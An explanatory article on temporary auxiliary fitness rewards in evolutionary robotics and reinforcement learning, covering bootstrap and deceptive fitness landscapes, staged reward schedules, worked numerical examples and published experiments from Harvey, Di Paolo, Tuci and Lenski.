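# Temporary fitness rewards: adding an auxiliary reward, removing it, and finding out whether the behaviour persists

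## Evolved controllers and the problem of the first useful step

A temporary fitness reward is an extra score that a designer gives an artificial agent for an intermediate behaviour while the agent cannot yet do the real task, and later removes. The practice comes mainly from evolutionary robotics, where researchers breed robot control programs by variation and selection instead of writing them by hand. A closely related practice exists in reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error from numerical rewards. Designers use a temporary reward when a behaviour helps only in combination with another one. For example, a light that marks food is no use to a robot that has no tendency to move towards lights.

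These experiments evolve a controller, the program that turns an agent's sensor readings into actions. The controller is often a small neural network. In *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) found that about 40% of the field's work used neural networks and about 30% used evolvable programs. The typical robot in their survey is a wheeled machine 5 to 20 cm across, and the typical task is simple, such as driving without hitting anything or homing in on a lamp.

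### One generation at a time

The standard cycle, as the review *Evolutionary robotics* describes it, goes like this:

1. A computer generates a first population of genotypes, usually at random. A genotype is a string of symbols or numbers that encodes a controller.
2. The computer translates each genotype into its controller, installs the controller in a real or simulated robot, and lets the robot act in its environment for a while.
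3. A fitness function, the rule that scores each controller, turns what the robot did into a number.
4. Controllers with high numbers become parents.
5. The parents' genotypes pass to the offspring with random changes. Mutation alters single symbols, and crossover joins pieces from two parents. The offspring go back to step 2, and the cycle repeats until some controller is good enough or the budget runs out.

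An early experiment on a physical robot shows the scale of such a run. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, hung a robot from a gantry at the University of Sussex and evolved controllers to bring it to a sheet of white paper on a wall. The population was 30 controllers. Each had four trials of about 25 seconds, all starting from the same far corner but facing different ways. During a trial, an overseeing program measured the robot's distance from the wall opposite the paper 20 times and added up the measurements, so a controller scored best by getting near the paper early and staying there. The controller's fitness was the lowest of its four sums. The best controller was twice as likely to breed as the median one and also went into the next generation unchanged. Each generation took about an hour and a half.

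Each evaluation reduced up to eighty measurements to a single score, and selection acts only on that score. If a controller made one excellent turn in the seventh second and wasted the rest of its time, the score covers both, and the offspring inherit both. This is crude, but it requires little from the designer. Scholarpedia's *Evolutionary Robotics* describes the method as needing only sparse feedback, namely one measure of overall performance.

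A reinforcement learner can use more of the record. In the temporal-difference family of methods the learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward it can expect from situation s onwards, and corrects the estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the reward for that step and s′ is the situation the step led to. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. A reward in the seventh second immediately changes the estimate for that second, and over repeated attempts it also changes the estimates for the sixth and then the fifth. The learner can therefore reinforce one good turn without reinforcing everything else that happened in the same run.

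Some reinforcement learning methods come close to evolution, though, because they weight every action by the total reward of the whole attempt. A learner also needs some reward to start from. If all estimates begin at zero and r is zero at every step of every attempt, the bracket in the formula stays at zero and the estimates never change.

### What the designer adds and takes away

With a temporary reward in place, the fitness of controller c in generation g has two parts:

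F(c, g) = T(c) + w(g) · A(c)

T is the task reward, the score for the outcome the designer ultimately wants. A is the auxiliary reward, an extra score for an intermediate behaviour that the designer does not want for itself. The weight w(g) sets how much A counts in generation g. A staged schedule is a plan for changing the weight, or replacing the fitness function altogether, during the run. Withdrawal is the point or period at which w falls to zero, and persistence means that later generations still show the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, adding rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. One variety, potential-based shaping, makes each step's extra reward the discounted change in a score attached to states, which leaves the best course of action unchanged.

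Because the task and auxiliary rewards are added together, a high auxiliary reward can outweigh a low task reward. Suppose one controller earns 0 on the task and 5 on the auxiliary behaviour, while another earns 3 and 1. With an auxiliary weight of w = 1, the totals are 5 and 4, so selection favours the controller that cannot do the task. With w = 0, the order reverses. Removing the auxiliary reward therefore changes which controllers selection favours, sometimes within one generation.

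### When every score is zero

Téllez and Angulo's *Progressive Design through Staged Evolution* uses a cleaning task as a test bed, and this task illustrates why anyone would accept that complication. A small wheeled robot with a gripper starts somewhere in a walled arena of 60 by 35 cm. It must find a stick, grasp it and take it out of the arena.

Suppose the fitness function gives one point per stick removed and nothing for partial progress. To use invented numbers, suppose one random controller in a hundred steers towards sticks, one in a hundred of those closes the gripper at the right moment, and one in a hundred of those carries the stick out. Then only one controller in a million scores a point, and a population of 100 would take around 10,000 generations to produce one. Until then every controller has a fitness of zero, so one that steers towards sticks is no more likely to reproduce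 than one that spins on the spot. Even if it reproduces by luck, mutation will probably spoil the steering before any of its descendants can also grip.

Suppose the designer adds an auxiliary reward for steering towards sticks, a behaviour that earns nothing under the task reward alone. The first generation probably contains a controller that earns the new reward. Its descendants take over the population, so the search for gripping and carrying starts among robots that already reach sticks. The chance of a controller having the remaining steps is then one in ten thousand, so finding one takes about 100 generations. This figure is meaningful only as an order of magnitude, because it treats each mutated offspring as an independent draw for the missing steps, which real mutation is not.

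Selection cannot start when all early controllers score about the same on the task, which researchers call the bootstrap problem. Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen (2015) describe it in terms of a fitness landscape in *Evolution of Hybrid Robotic Controllers for Complex Tasks*. Evolution follows slopes in fitness, but a random first population may lie in a flat region, where it drifts.

On real robots the scores are seldom exactly equal, but differences caused by noise are no more help to selection. The Sussex group had this problem with the white paper target. Two runs from random populations had made little progress after 15 generations, and the group found that a random population's fitness scores were mostly noise. (A software error had also switched off the robot's touch sensors, which made the task harder than intended.) So Harvey and colleagues watched 30 random controllers and chose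 by eye. Two of the controllers drove forward and changed how they moved when the white target came into view. The group filled a new population with clones of one of these and went back to scoring with the fitness function. In two runs from such a start, very fit controllers appeared in fewer than ten generations. The group had used human judgement of what looked "interesting" as an auxiliary criterion for one generation, then removed it. With only two runs of each kind, the evidence is thin, and the group claimed no statistical significance for it.

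Deception is a different problem, in which the fitness gradient leads towards a poor solution. Duarte and colleagues mention a navigation task, from work by Celis and others, in which a robot has to get round an obstacle to reach its goal. If fitness is closeness to the goal, the best early controllers drive straight at it and end up against the obstacle. A controller that begins to go round must first move away from the goal, which lowers its score. Under deception, the best score rises for a time and then stops improving, whereas in a bootstrap failure it never rises above the minimum.

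Flat and deceptive landscapes also need different remedies. Almost any auxiliary reward that separates slightly useful controllers from useless ones will get selection started on a flat landscape. A deceptive landscape needs a reward for the right detour, which a human user supplied in the obstacle task by marking a way-point for the robot to pass through. A careless auxiliary reward can also make a flat landscape deceptive. If the designer of the cleaning robot rewards every second spent near a stick, a robot that parks beside one and never grips it may score very well.

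Some researchers avoid both problems by not using the task score to guide selection. In novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley developed, selection favours controllers that behave differently from earlier ones, and the task score is used only to recognise a solution. Controllers differ in behaviour from the first generation, so selection can act from the start. The review *Evolutionary robotics* reports repeated cases in which novelty search did better than selection for performance. But someone still has to choose which features of behaviour to compare, which brings back some of the designer's knowledge, and Duarte and colleagues note that a good choice is not always easy to find.

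### From a pigeon to a gantry

Training by successive approximation, which means rewarding responses that come closer and closer to the desired one, is older than robotics. *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004) traces its history in the work of the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose 1938 book *The Behavior of Organisms* already contained studies of it. Skinner first shaped an animal's behaviour by hand in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis, when he and his students tried to teach a pigeon to bowl. According to Karen Pryor's note introducing Peterson's *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping*, Skinner worked the feeder switch himself, rewarding the bird first for looking at the ball, then for touching it, then for pecking. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (2022), Skinner recalls that the sight so impressed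 his student Keller Breland that Breland gave up a promising career in psychology to train animals commercially.

Each reward in that sequence was temporary. Once the pigeon was touching the ball, it no longer got food for just looking at it. It kept looking anyway, presumably because it had to look at the ball to hit it, so the later reward still reinforced the earlier behaviour indirectly.

Roboticists took up a similar plan in the early 1990s and called it incremental evolution. In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff argued that control systems would become too complex to design by hand, and that they should be evolved incrementally instead. The group put this into practice in its gantry experiments, where the first target was a strip of white paper 150 cm wide. They then took the 12th generation from that stage, swapped the strip for a target 22 cm wide, and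 changed the fitness function to reward closeness to the target's centre. Within six generations they had a controller that found the small target, and still found it when they moved it, changed its shape or started the robot somewhere else.

For comparison, Harvey and colleagues ran a population from the same original clones on the small target throughout. It produced high scorers after 15 generations, against 12 plus 6 for the staged run, so the stepping stone saved no time. However, the controllers from the direct run coped much worse with changed conditions. There was only one run of each kind, and they call the result only suggestive. The best controller on the wide strip also did very poorly on the small target, and a different member of the population was a better starting point, so scoring well on an approximation of a task does not guarantee progress on the task itself.

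Published successes of this kind should be discounted somewhat because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, most attempts that produced no working controller were probably never published.

Designers have disagreed about how much of this help to allow. Every auxiliary reward reflects the designer's idea of how to do the task, and part of the attraction of evolution was that it might find solutions nobody had thought of. *Competitive Relative Performance and Fitness Selection for Evolutionary Robotics* (2003) therefore proposes a fitness function that deals with the bootstrap problem early in a run and limits human bias in selection later. Téllez and Angulo describe a related design with two modes, in which a controller earns partial credit only while it fails to complete the task. For robots with many sensors and motors, they reject the worry about bias and consider heavy use of outside knowledge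 inevitable. Their own method evolves a few parts of the controller on a simple task, freezes them, and then evolves further parts around them. The early parts cannot decay when the score changes, because they no longer mutate.

Most evolved controllers have no such protection. The whole genotype stays open to mutation, and a behaviour lasts only as long as selection keeps removing the copies that have lost it. The gantry robots kept approaching white paper after the first fitness function was replaced, but the second function also rewarded approaching white paper. In a third experiment, the score rewarded approaching a white triangle and penalised approaching a white rectangle. About 15 generations later, descendants of the same population were approaching the triangle and not the rectangle. Neither change of score removed the reward for approach altogether, which would have left the behaviour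 to persist only if it helped with some other task. Only that kind of removal can show whether an auxiliary reward is needed just to establish a behaviour or for as long as the behaviour lasts.

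## How rewarding approach to a cue makes the cue matter to selection

A robot may need to approach a light to learn what it indicates, even if approaching gains it nothing on average. Selection on the task reward alone then gives robots that approach no advantage, so learning that depends on approach is less likely to evolve. An invented task with small numbers illustrates this problem and how temporarily rewarding approach overcomes it.

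A robot's life in this task consists of ten trials in an arena with two ends. In each trial a light comes on at a random end, and the robot has time to visit only one end. A target lies at one of the ends, and the robot can sense it only by standing on it. In half of all lives the target is always at the lit end, and in the other half it is always at the opposite end. At birth the robot has no information about which kind of life it is in. Its score is the share of trials in which it reaches the target, averaged over equal numbers of both kinds of life.

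Four controllers differ in how they treat the light. An ignorer picks an end regardless of the light. An approacher always goes to the light, and an avoider always goes to the other end. A learner goes to the light in the first trial. For the remaining nine trials, it keeps going to the light if it found the target there, and otherwise goes to the opposite end.

| Controller | Score when target is at the light | Score when target is opposite | Both kinds of life count equally | Lives with target at the light count three times |
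|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Approacher | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Avoider | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Learner | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.975 |

To become a learner, an ignorer needs both a tendency to go to the light and a rule that reverses this tendency after the robot visits the light and finds no target. With equal counting, the tendency alone scores 0.5. So does the rule alone, because a robot with no tendency to go to the light has nothing to reverse. Together they score 0.95. As with the stick-removing robot, both have to arise by chance before selection can favour either.

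This plateau slows evolution but doesn't stop it, because a line of approachers that survives by luck may acquire the reversal rule before it dies out. How long that takes depends on the size of the population and on how many changes the rule requires.

The exact tie at 0.5 also depends on how the designer combines the lives. If the designer took the lower of a controller's two averages, much as the Sussex group took the lowest of four trials, the approacher would score 0 and the ignorer 0.5, so the step towards learning would lower the score. Random sampling can instead help the approacher. If each controller lives four lives of randomly drawn kinds, an approacher has a 5 in 16 chance of getting at least three with the target at the light, and so of scoring 0.75 or more. An ignorer scores that well about once in a thousand evaluations. A designer who breeds only from the top scorers will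 therefore promote some approachers by chance, along with just as many avoiders.

### Biasing the score and removing the bias

If the designer counts the lives with the target at the light three times as heavily, the approacher scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.75 and the learner scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.9) / 4 = 0.975. The ignorer stays at 0.5. Approach now raises the score by itself, and adding the reversal rule raises it again, so the two changes can evolve one at a time. Running three times as many lives with the target at the light would have the same effect on average, so the designer can introduce the bias through the environment without changing the scoring rule.

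Early controllers rarely approach a light cleanly. More often they veer towards it slightly more than half the time, so it matters that the bias rewards partial approach too. Let *a* be the share of trials in which a robot without the reversal rule goes to the light. With equal counting its score is

0.5*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*) = 0.5

for every value of *a*. With the three-to-one bias it is

0.75*a* + 0.25(1 − *a*) = 0.25 + 0.5*a*.

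If half the controllers in a population go to the light in 40% of trials and the other half in 60%, equal counting gives both halves a score of 0.5, and they leave equal numbers of offspring. With the bias, they score 0.45 and 0.55. If offspring numbers are proportional to scores, the average rate of approach rises from 50% to 51% in one generation, before any mutation. The gain is small, but it repeats for as long as the controllers differ. The light now matters to selection in the sense that differences in how controllers respond to it go together with differences in fitness.

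The bias is an auxiliary reward, although the designer never measures a robot's distance from the light. Write S₁ for a controller's score when the target is at the light and S₂ for its score when the target is opposite. The task reward T is the plain average of the two. The biased score is then

0.75S₁ + 0.25S₂ = T + 0.25(S₁ − S₂),

which has the form T + wA from the previous section, with A = S₁ − S₂ and w = 0.25. The auxiliary part A is 1 for the approacher, 0 for the ignorer and only 0.1 for the learner. So the bias helps the approacher far more than it helps the learner, and it narrows the gap between them.

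Restoring equal counting sets w to zero and undoes both effects. The learner's lead over the approacher grows from 0.225 to 0.45, and the approacher's lead over the ignorer falls from 0.25 to zero. If offspring numbers are proportional to scores, a learner leaves 1.3 times as many offspring as an approacher with the bias and 1.9 times as many without it.

These two leads always move in opposite directions. If *p* is the share of the total weight that goes to lives with the target at the light, they are:

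- approacher over ignorer: *p* − 0.5
- learner over approacher: 0.9(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.6, approach is worth 0.1 and learning adds a further 0.36. At *p* = 0.9, approach is worth 0.4 and learning adds only 0.09, which a noisy evaluation could easily hide. At *p* = 1, the target is at the light in every life, so learning adds nothing. A strong bias establishes approach quickly but then slows the evolution of learning, which is one argument for removing the bias.

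A designer could instead reward visits to the light directly, which is simpler to build, by adding a bonus of *w* times the share of trials that end there. The approacher ends every trial at the light, and the learner ends 55% of them there (all ten trials in one kind of life and one of the ten in the other). The approacher's total is then 0.5 + *w* and the learner's is 0.95 + 0.55*w*, so they tie at *w* = 1 and the approacher wins above that. The direct bonus is easier to set too high than the reweighting of lives, under which the learner stays ahead at every value of *p* below 1 because the designer still rewards only reaching the target.

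After the designer removes the bias, the learner still has to go to the light ten times out of ten when the target is there, but trying the light first no longer gives it an advantage. A learner that tries the opposite end first and reverses after a failure also scores 0.95 under equal counting, so the first choice can drift from then on. The timing of removal matters because the whole tendency to approach can drift if the designer removes the bias while the population still consists of plain approachers.

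### Yamauchi and Beer's landmark task

In 1994 Yamauchi and Beer faced a harder version of this problem when they tried to evolve a neural network for a simulated agent in a landmark task, where the agent had to learn how the landmark related to the goal. They wanted a single integrated network that would both move the agent and do the learning, with no internal divisions imposed by the designer. *Evolving integrated controllers for autonomous learning robots using dynamic neural networks* (Tuci, Harvey and Quinn, 2002) reports that the attempt failed. Yamauchi and Beer ended up dividing the controller into modules, evolving each one independently, and giving the agent a hard-wired reinforcement signal.

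Both measures reduce what has to evolve. A module that evolves separately can be scored before the other modules exist, so it avoids the plateau on which approach and reversal raise the score only in combination. A built-in reinforcement signal removes the need to evolve an interpretation of the sensor that detects the goal. However, the designer has to decide in advance how to divide the functions, and Tuci and colleagues call this division arbitrary. A plateau like the one in the example would explain why the integrated network failed, but so would an unsuitable network size or mutation rate, and the failure alone is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

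Tuci and colleagues then succeeded with an integrated network. It controlled a Khepera, a small wheeled robot common in research, which had to approach or avoid a light depending on where a reward zone lay. Harvey later described the task, in *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, as learning and relearning a correlation between a visual landmark and a goal, where the correlation changes at unexpected intervals. This is harder than the invented task, in which the correlation holds for a whole life. In the Khepera task, a rule that has worked for several trials may stop working in the next, so the robot can never treat it as settled.

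The journal version, *An evolutionary ecological approach to the study of learning behaviour* (Tuci, Quinn and Harvey, 2003), stresses how little the designers supplied. The network had no hand-designed modules and no external reinforcement signal. Its connection weights were also fixed during the robot's life, so the robot could not learn as most artificial networks do, by changing them.

The neurons in such a network are leaky integrators. Each one accumulates input and loses it at its own rate, so its activity reflects the recent past as well as the present. If the neurons also excite or inhibit one another in loops, the network can settle into one pattern of activity after finding the goal at the light and another after failing to find it there. The same light then produces different movements, even though no weight has changed. *Learning and evolution* reports that Yamauchi and Beer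 themselves evolved networks of this type, and describes their 1995 controllers as appearing to do reinforcement learning using only the dynamics of neuron activity. Fixed weights therefore cannot be the reason the integrated network failed in 1994.

Tuci and colleagues showed that evolution can produce an integrated learner for a landmark task. Their success is much weaker evidence about what made the difference, because they extended Yamauchi and Beer's task, used a different robot, and wrote an elaborate fitness function for that one task. They themselves emphasise ecology, meaning the environment and the demands it places on the robot. In their account, evolutionary and ecological contingencies shape both the controller and its responses, and they use the model to find the conditions under which learning evolves at all. Further simulations in the same line of work suggest that ecological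 factors can prevent selection from favouring parts of a learning mechanism that could benefit the agent. The approacher's tie with the ignorer is a simple example, since it results entirely from how often the target lies at the light.

### Two ways of scoring the same robot

The scoring rule in Ezequiel Di Paolo's *Evolving spike-timing-dependent plasticity for single-trial learning in robots* (2003) contains the same plateau in an almost pure form, and two ways to get past it. The evolved robots had to approach a light, but move away from it once they had heard an unpleasant sound. The sound occurred in half of the trials, and only after the robot had covered more than half of its initial distance to the light. Each light stayed on for between 7.5 and 12.5 simulated seconds. The population was 30 robots, each with a network of six neurons.

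In a normal trial the score depends on how close the robot is to the light, averaged over the trial:

P = (1 − M²) × average of *f*, where *f* = 1 − *d*/D.

Here *d* is the robot's current distance from the light and *D* is its distance at the start. If the robot is further from the light than it was at the start, *f* is zero. *M* measures the average difference in activity between the two motors, so turning lowers the robot's fitness. A robot that drives quickly and directly to the light scores close to 1.

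For the trials with a sound, Di Paolo considered two rules. Under the first, the robot scores 1 − P for the whole trial. A robot that behaves in the same way in both kinds of trial then averages

(P + 1 − P) / 2 = 0.5,

whatever P is. It makes no difference whether the robot drives to the light, drives away or stands still. Di Paolo notes that a random population already performs at 50% of the maximum under this rule and will not evolve to regulate its behaviour. His remedy was to evolve approach on its own first, for a small number of generations. This corresponds to *p* = 1 in the invented task, a complete bias towards the cases in which approach is correct, followed by its removal.

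Here, unlike in the invented task, approaching the light also lets a robot hear the sound. A robot that never gets halfway to the light never hears it, so no mutation that affects its response to the sound can change its score. After the preliminary stage, the robots do hear the sound, so a mutant that turns away when it hears it can outscore its relatives. Selection can then favour that mutant, even though approach by itself scores 0.5 again.

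Under the second rule, the robot scores 1 − P if it has heard the sound at least once, and P otherwise. A robot that stands still now scores zero in every trial, and one that moves a little closer scores a little more in both kinds of trial. Di Paolo concludes that this rule needs no preliminary stage, because it rewards approach until the robot hears the sound.

Judging by the formula, the second rule rewards closer approach only up to about the point where the robots begin to hear the sound. A robot that stops just short of halfway never triggers the sound and can earn nearly 0.5 in every trial. A robot that drives right up to the light and ignores the sound also averages 0.5, because its losses in the other trials cancel its gains in the normal ones. Beyond the halfway point, then, the score rises only if the robots respond to the sound. That may be enough for this task, because once robots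 hear the sound, selection can favour those that respond to it.

Di Paolo took an incremental approach, and the evolved robots learned to avoid the light after the sound. Their connections changed during life under a rule that strengthened or weakened each one according to the timing of individual nerve impulses over some tens of milliseconds. The final strengths carried no information about whether a robot was approaching or avoiding the light. The memory was instead in the network's activity, as it was in the fixed-weight Khepera controller. Performance got worse when the strengths were held constant, so the continuing changes helped to sustain the right pattern of activity.

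Di Paolo's first rule with a preliminary stage fully meets the definition of a temporary fitness reward, whereas his second rule makes approach a permanent part of the task.

### Rewarding approach until a tone sounds

Giovanni Pini and Elio Tuci (2007) used the permanent kind of reward in *On the Design of Neuro-controllers for Individual and Social Learning Behaviour*. A simulated e-puck, a small wheeled robot, lives for ten trials and starts each one between 55 and 65 cm from a light. Until a tone sounds, the robot earns fitness for getting as close to the light as possible, and a trial succeeds when it comes within 5 cm. The tone can sound in any trial, including the first, but only once in a life. It starts when the robot has covered half the distance to the light and lasts three to four seconds. From then on, the robot earns fitness for moving away from the light, and a trial succeeds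 when it reaches one and a half times its starting distance.

The task reward here already favours approaching the light over ignoring it. If the tone were equally likely to come in each of the ten trials, an average of 4.5 trials would precede it, and a robot that could only approach would act correctly in all of those. A robot that ignored the light would do poorly in those trials and would rarely hear the tone. Selection can therefore establish approach first and the response to the tone later, without changing the scoring between generations.

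In the landmark task, whether the robot should approach depends on a relation it has to discover from the results of its own visits. In the tone task, approach is correct from the start of every life until a tone sounds, which the robot detects with a noiseless sensor that reads 0 or 1. The robot has to remember for the rest of its life that the tone has sounded, which is a real demand on a network with fixed weights, but it never has to infer from a failed visit that the target is elsewhere.

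Pini and Tuci's controller had 16 neurons. Eleven received input from the sensors, three connected with one another in loops, and two drove the wheels. Evolution set 69 numbers, including 48 connection weights and 16 decay constants, which determine how fast each neuron loses its activity. These rates of loss could differ by a factor of about 400, so a controller could evolve both quick steering and a lasting record of the tone.

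The same controller also had to learn socially. In a first trial, a robot stayed close to a demonstrator, a genetically identical robot that had already learned to approach or avoid the light. In a second trial, without the demonstrator, the robot had to repeat the demonstrator's behaviour. In the first phase of evolution, each genotype went through 120 trials: 40 with one robot, 40 with two and 40 with three. The three best of the 80 genotypes passed unchanged into the next generation, and the rest of that generation came from parents chosen with probability proportional to fitness. Pini and Tuci present the result as a proof of concept that evolution can put both kinds of learning into a single network.

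Robots earn this reward for approach only in the trials before the tone, but every generation earns it again. A tone task can show that rewarding approach gives robots the experience they need for a second behaviour. Because the reward is never removed across generations, the task can't show whether approach would persist in a lineage after a designer removed it.

### Recognising a reward that nobody signals

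The learner in the invented task must also be able to treat the floor sensor's response to the target as a success, an ability taken for granted in the table of scores. Harvey emphasises that evolved robots receive no feedback about how much fitness they are accumulating. The floor sensor's reading is just another input, and a robot responds to it usefully only if it has inherited a network that does so.

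Sheneman and Hintze (2017), in *Evolving autonomous learning in cognitive networks*, make the same point about animals. No signal is good or bad in itself, and even food works as a reward only because the organism has evolved a mechanism for treating it as one. They tested whether such a mechanism could evolve in networks of simple logic gates. Their agents moved on a grid of 64 by 64 tiles, starting 32 tiles from a goal. Each tile displayed an arrow along the shortest path to the goal. Each agent had four options, which the program randomly assigned at birth to four actions: going forward, turning left, turning right and doing nothing. The agent had to find out which of the 24 possible assignments applied to it.

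The agents had no direct feedback about their actions, though they could see how the arrow changed after each one. Some populations had access to "feedback gates", which alter their own probabilities during the agent's life in response to a signal that the network itself generates. Sheneman and Hintze ran 300 experiments of 500,000 generations under each of three conditions:

| Gates available to evolution | Runs in which agents never reached the goal | Performance in the other runs |
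|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic only | 300 of 300 | none |
| Deterministic only | 225 of 300 | never more than five times |
| Deterministic, probabilistic and feedback | 75 of 300 | five times on average; nine for the best agent |

When Sheneman and Hintze stopped the feedback gates of evolved agents from changing, performance fell sharply, so the agents were relying on them. Over an agent's life, its gates also gained information about its particular assignment, and agents whose gates gained more performed better (a correlation of 0.92). Evolution had therefore produced an internal way to judge success without any external signal to copy. But a quarter of the runs with feedback gates had not reached the goal after half a million generations, which suggests that this ability is hard to evolve.

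In a later experiment, recognition of reward evolved under a fitness function that included only the task reward. Ben-Iwhiwhu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems*, evolved controllers for a branching maze in which the agent sees each location as a small grey image. All the junctions look alike, and so do all the corridors. One end point holds the goal, and the agent earns a positive reward for reaching it and nothing for reaching any other end point. A wrong action, such as trying to turn in a corridor, ends the attempt and may bring a penalty. The goal moves at an unpredictable time, and the agent has to search again.

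Fitness was the sum of these rewards over all attempts. The controller never received the reward as an input, so it had to determine from the images whether it had found the goal. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues report that the evolved networks came to recognise such reward cues. Some also developed neurons that became active at particular places in the maze. The system adapted faster than some non-evolutionary methods of the time and also worked in a maze built in Minecraft.

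This task contains a plateau much like the one in the light example. If a maze has four ends, each equally likely to hold the goal, and the goal stays in place for ten attempts, a controller that always goes to the same end scores 0.25 on average. The average is also 0.25 for a controller that tries different ends without recognising the goal, and for one that would recognise the goal but never varies its route. A controller that tries the ends in turn and stays with the goal once found misses the goal 1.5 times on average and scores 0.85. Searching and recognising raise the score only together, just as approach and reversal do, yet the combination evolved without a temporary reward for either.

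Several features of the experiment may have helped. Even at the beginning, controllers that made wrong moves in the corridors scored worse than those that reached an end, so selection could first produce a population that completed the maze reliably. A separate network, trained by ordinary gradient methods, had already compressed the images into a few useful features, so controllers needed to evolve less to recognise the goal. Evolution could also use neurons that switch learning on and off in other parts of the network, which provided a ready-made way to change behaviour after a success or a failure. Each of these features makes the next rewarded behaviour easier to reach from the last one, which is also what a temporary reward for approach is meant to do.

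## Choosing the behaviour to reward and adding it to the fitness score

The maze controllers evolved without a temporary reward, and a run that looks stuck may not need one either. The right remedy depends on whether its scores are flat, deceptive or still slowly improving. If the run has just been too short, the simplest remedy is to let it continue.

### Flat, deceptive or too short

A designer can check for a flat score before the first generation breeds by evaluating every random controller twice and correlating the two sets of scores. The closer the correlation *r* is to zero, the more the differences in score are due to luck rather than ability. If the chosen parents beat the population average by 10 points in one evaluation, they will beat it by about 10*r* points on average in the next, so at *r* = 0.05 only about half a point of their lead reflects ability.

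A low *r* may only mean that the controllers need more trials. The average of *n* trials correlates with the average of another *n* trials at

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

At *r* = 0.05, four trials give 0.17 and fifty give 0.72. Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen could run fifty trials per controller in *Structured Composition of Evolved Robotic Controllers* because they evolved in simulation. On the Sussex gantry, fifty trials per controller would have taken about 19 hours per generation, so choosing a starting controller by eye was a reasonable shortcut. Extra trials don't help if no controller ever scores.

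Deception is harder to recognise from a single run. In one experiment, Duarte and colleagues evolved controllers for an e-puck robot that had to find the narrow exit of a room with obstacles. They ran evolution ten times with the same fitness function, for 500 generations each. Three runs produced controllers that found the exit in over 90% of trials. In the other seven, the robots circled or spun, sometimes left the room by chance, and often hit a wall or an obstacle. The three successes show that the score could guide evolution, so the other runs had probably settled on a poor solution. A designer who had seen only one of those seven might have blamed the failure on a flat score.

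A slow run can look like either. In *Evolution of Complex Autonomous Robot Behaviors using Competitive Fitness*, Nelson, Grant and colleagues evolved robots to play Capture the Flag, a team game in which a robot wins by getting close to the other team's goal. In one run in a difficult maze, no controller won both of its games in a single generation until after the 100th. Yet the population's total wins kept rising for another 200 generations.

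When a score stays at zero, there is no curve to inspect, and the designer can only count attempts. After N independent attempts without a success, the true success rate is probably below 3/N (with 95% confidence). Fifty failed runs are still compatible with a success rate of 6% per run, which may be good enough if each run takes little time and compute.

### A hard function with and without easier ones

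Digital organisms provide the best evidence that intermediate rewards can determine whether a complex feature evolves. They are computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for processing time, and they reproduce so fast that researchers can repeat a whole evolutionary history dozens of times. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started each population with 3,600 copies of a program that could only replicate. The program had 50 instructions, 35 of which did nothing.

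An organism that read in 32-bit strings and output the correct result of a logic function executed its instructions faster, and so reproduced faster. The hardest of the nine rewarded functions was EQU, which outputs 1 wherever two strings agree and 0 wherever they differ. The organisms had only one logical instruction, nand, which must be used at least five times to compute EQU. The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write for EQU took 19 instructions.

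A function that needs at least *n* uses of nand multiplied an organism's speed by 2ⁿ, from 2 for the easiest functions to 32 for EQU. Each function paid only once per lifetime. The researchers then varied which functions paid at all:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the eight simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
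| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row tested about 21.5 million genotypes each, against 12.2 million with all nine rewards, because their genomes stayed smaller and their generations were shorter. Too few attempts therefore doesn't explain their failure. EQU might still have evolved in a much longer run, but fifty failures are consistent with a success rate of at most 6%, and the rate with all rewards was many times higher.

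The middle row combines 36 sets of rewards, which leave out each single function and each pair of functions in turn. Lenski and colleagues ran ten populations under each set, and EQU evolved at least once under all 36, so no simple function or pair of them was indispensable. The overall drop in the success rate from 46% to 34% could be chance (p = 0.08, one-tailed). Ten populations per set are too few to show how much any one function matters. If leaving out a function cut the success rate to 15%, EQU would still have an 80% chance of evolving in at least one population out of ten.

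The simpler functions helped because EQU could reuse their instructions. In the population the researchers traced in most detail, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions. It needed 35 of them for EQU, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. Across the 23 successful populations, the parent of the first EQU organism could perform four to eight simpler functions (median seven). Each simpler function was missing from at least one of these parents.

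This suggests rewarding behaviours that share mechanisms with the target behaviour, and several of them if possible. Lenski and colleagues did not have to guess which ones to reward, because their list contained every logic function of one or two inputs except a trivial one that echoes its input. Designers of robot tasks seldom have such a complete list of easier, related behaviours.

The extra rewards also created costs. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU, 20 destroyed at least one other function. In the traced population, the mutation that produced EQU destroyed AND, so the organism gained a factor of 32 and lost a factor of 4. The mutation just before it had destroyed NAND and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that earlier mutation, EQU disappeared as well, so the harmful step had been necessary. A designer who insisted that robots keep every rewarded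 skill would have blocked this route. (The rewards stayed in place throughout these runs, which therefore do not test removal.)

### Setting the weight in a sum

The simplest way to reward the behaviour is to add its score A to the task score T, giving F = T + wA, where the designer chooses the weight w. Suppose A runs from 0 to 1, and let δ be the smallest task improvement that the auxiliary reward should never outweigh. Then w must be below δ. But w must also be large enough for early differences in A to stand out from the noise. If early controllers typically differ by 0.2 in A, and the noise in their average scores is about 0.1, then w should be above 0.5. With δ = 1, any weight between 0.5 and 1 will do. If the noise rises to 0.3, the lower limit becomes 1.5 and no fixed weight satisfies both conditions. The designer then needs more trials to reduce the noise, or a weight that starts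 high and falls.

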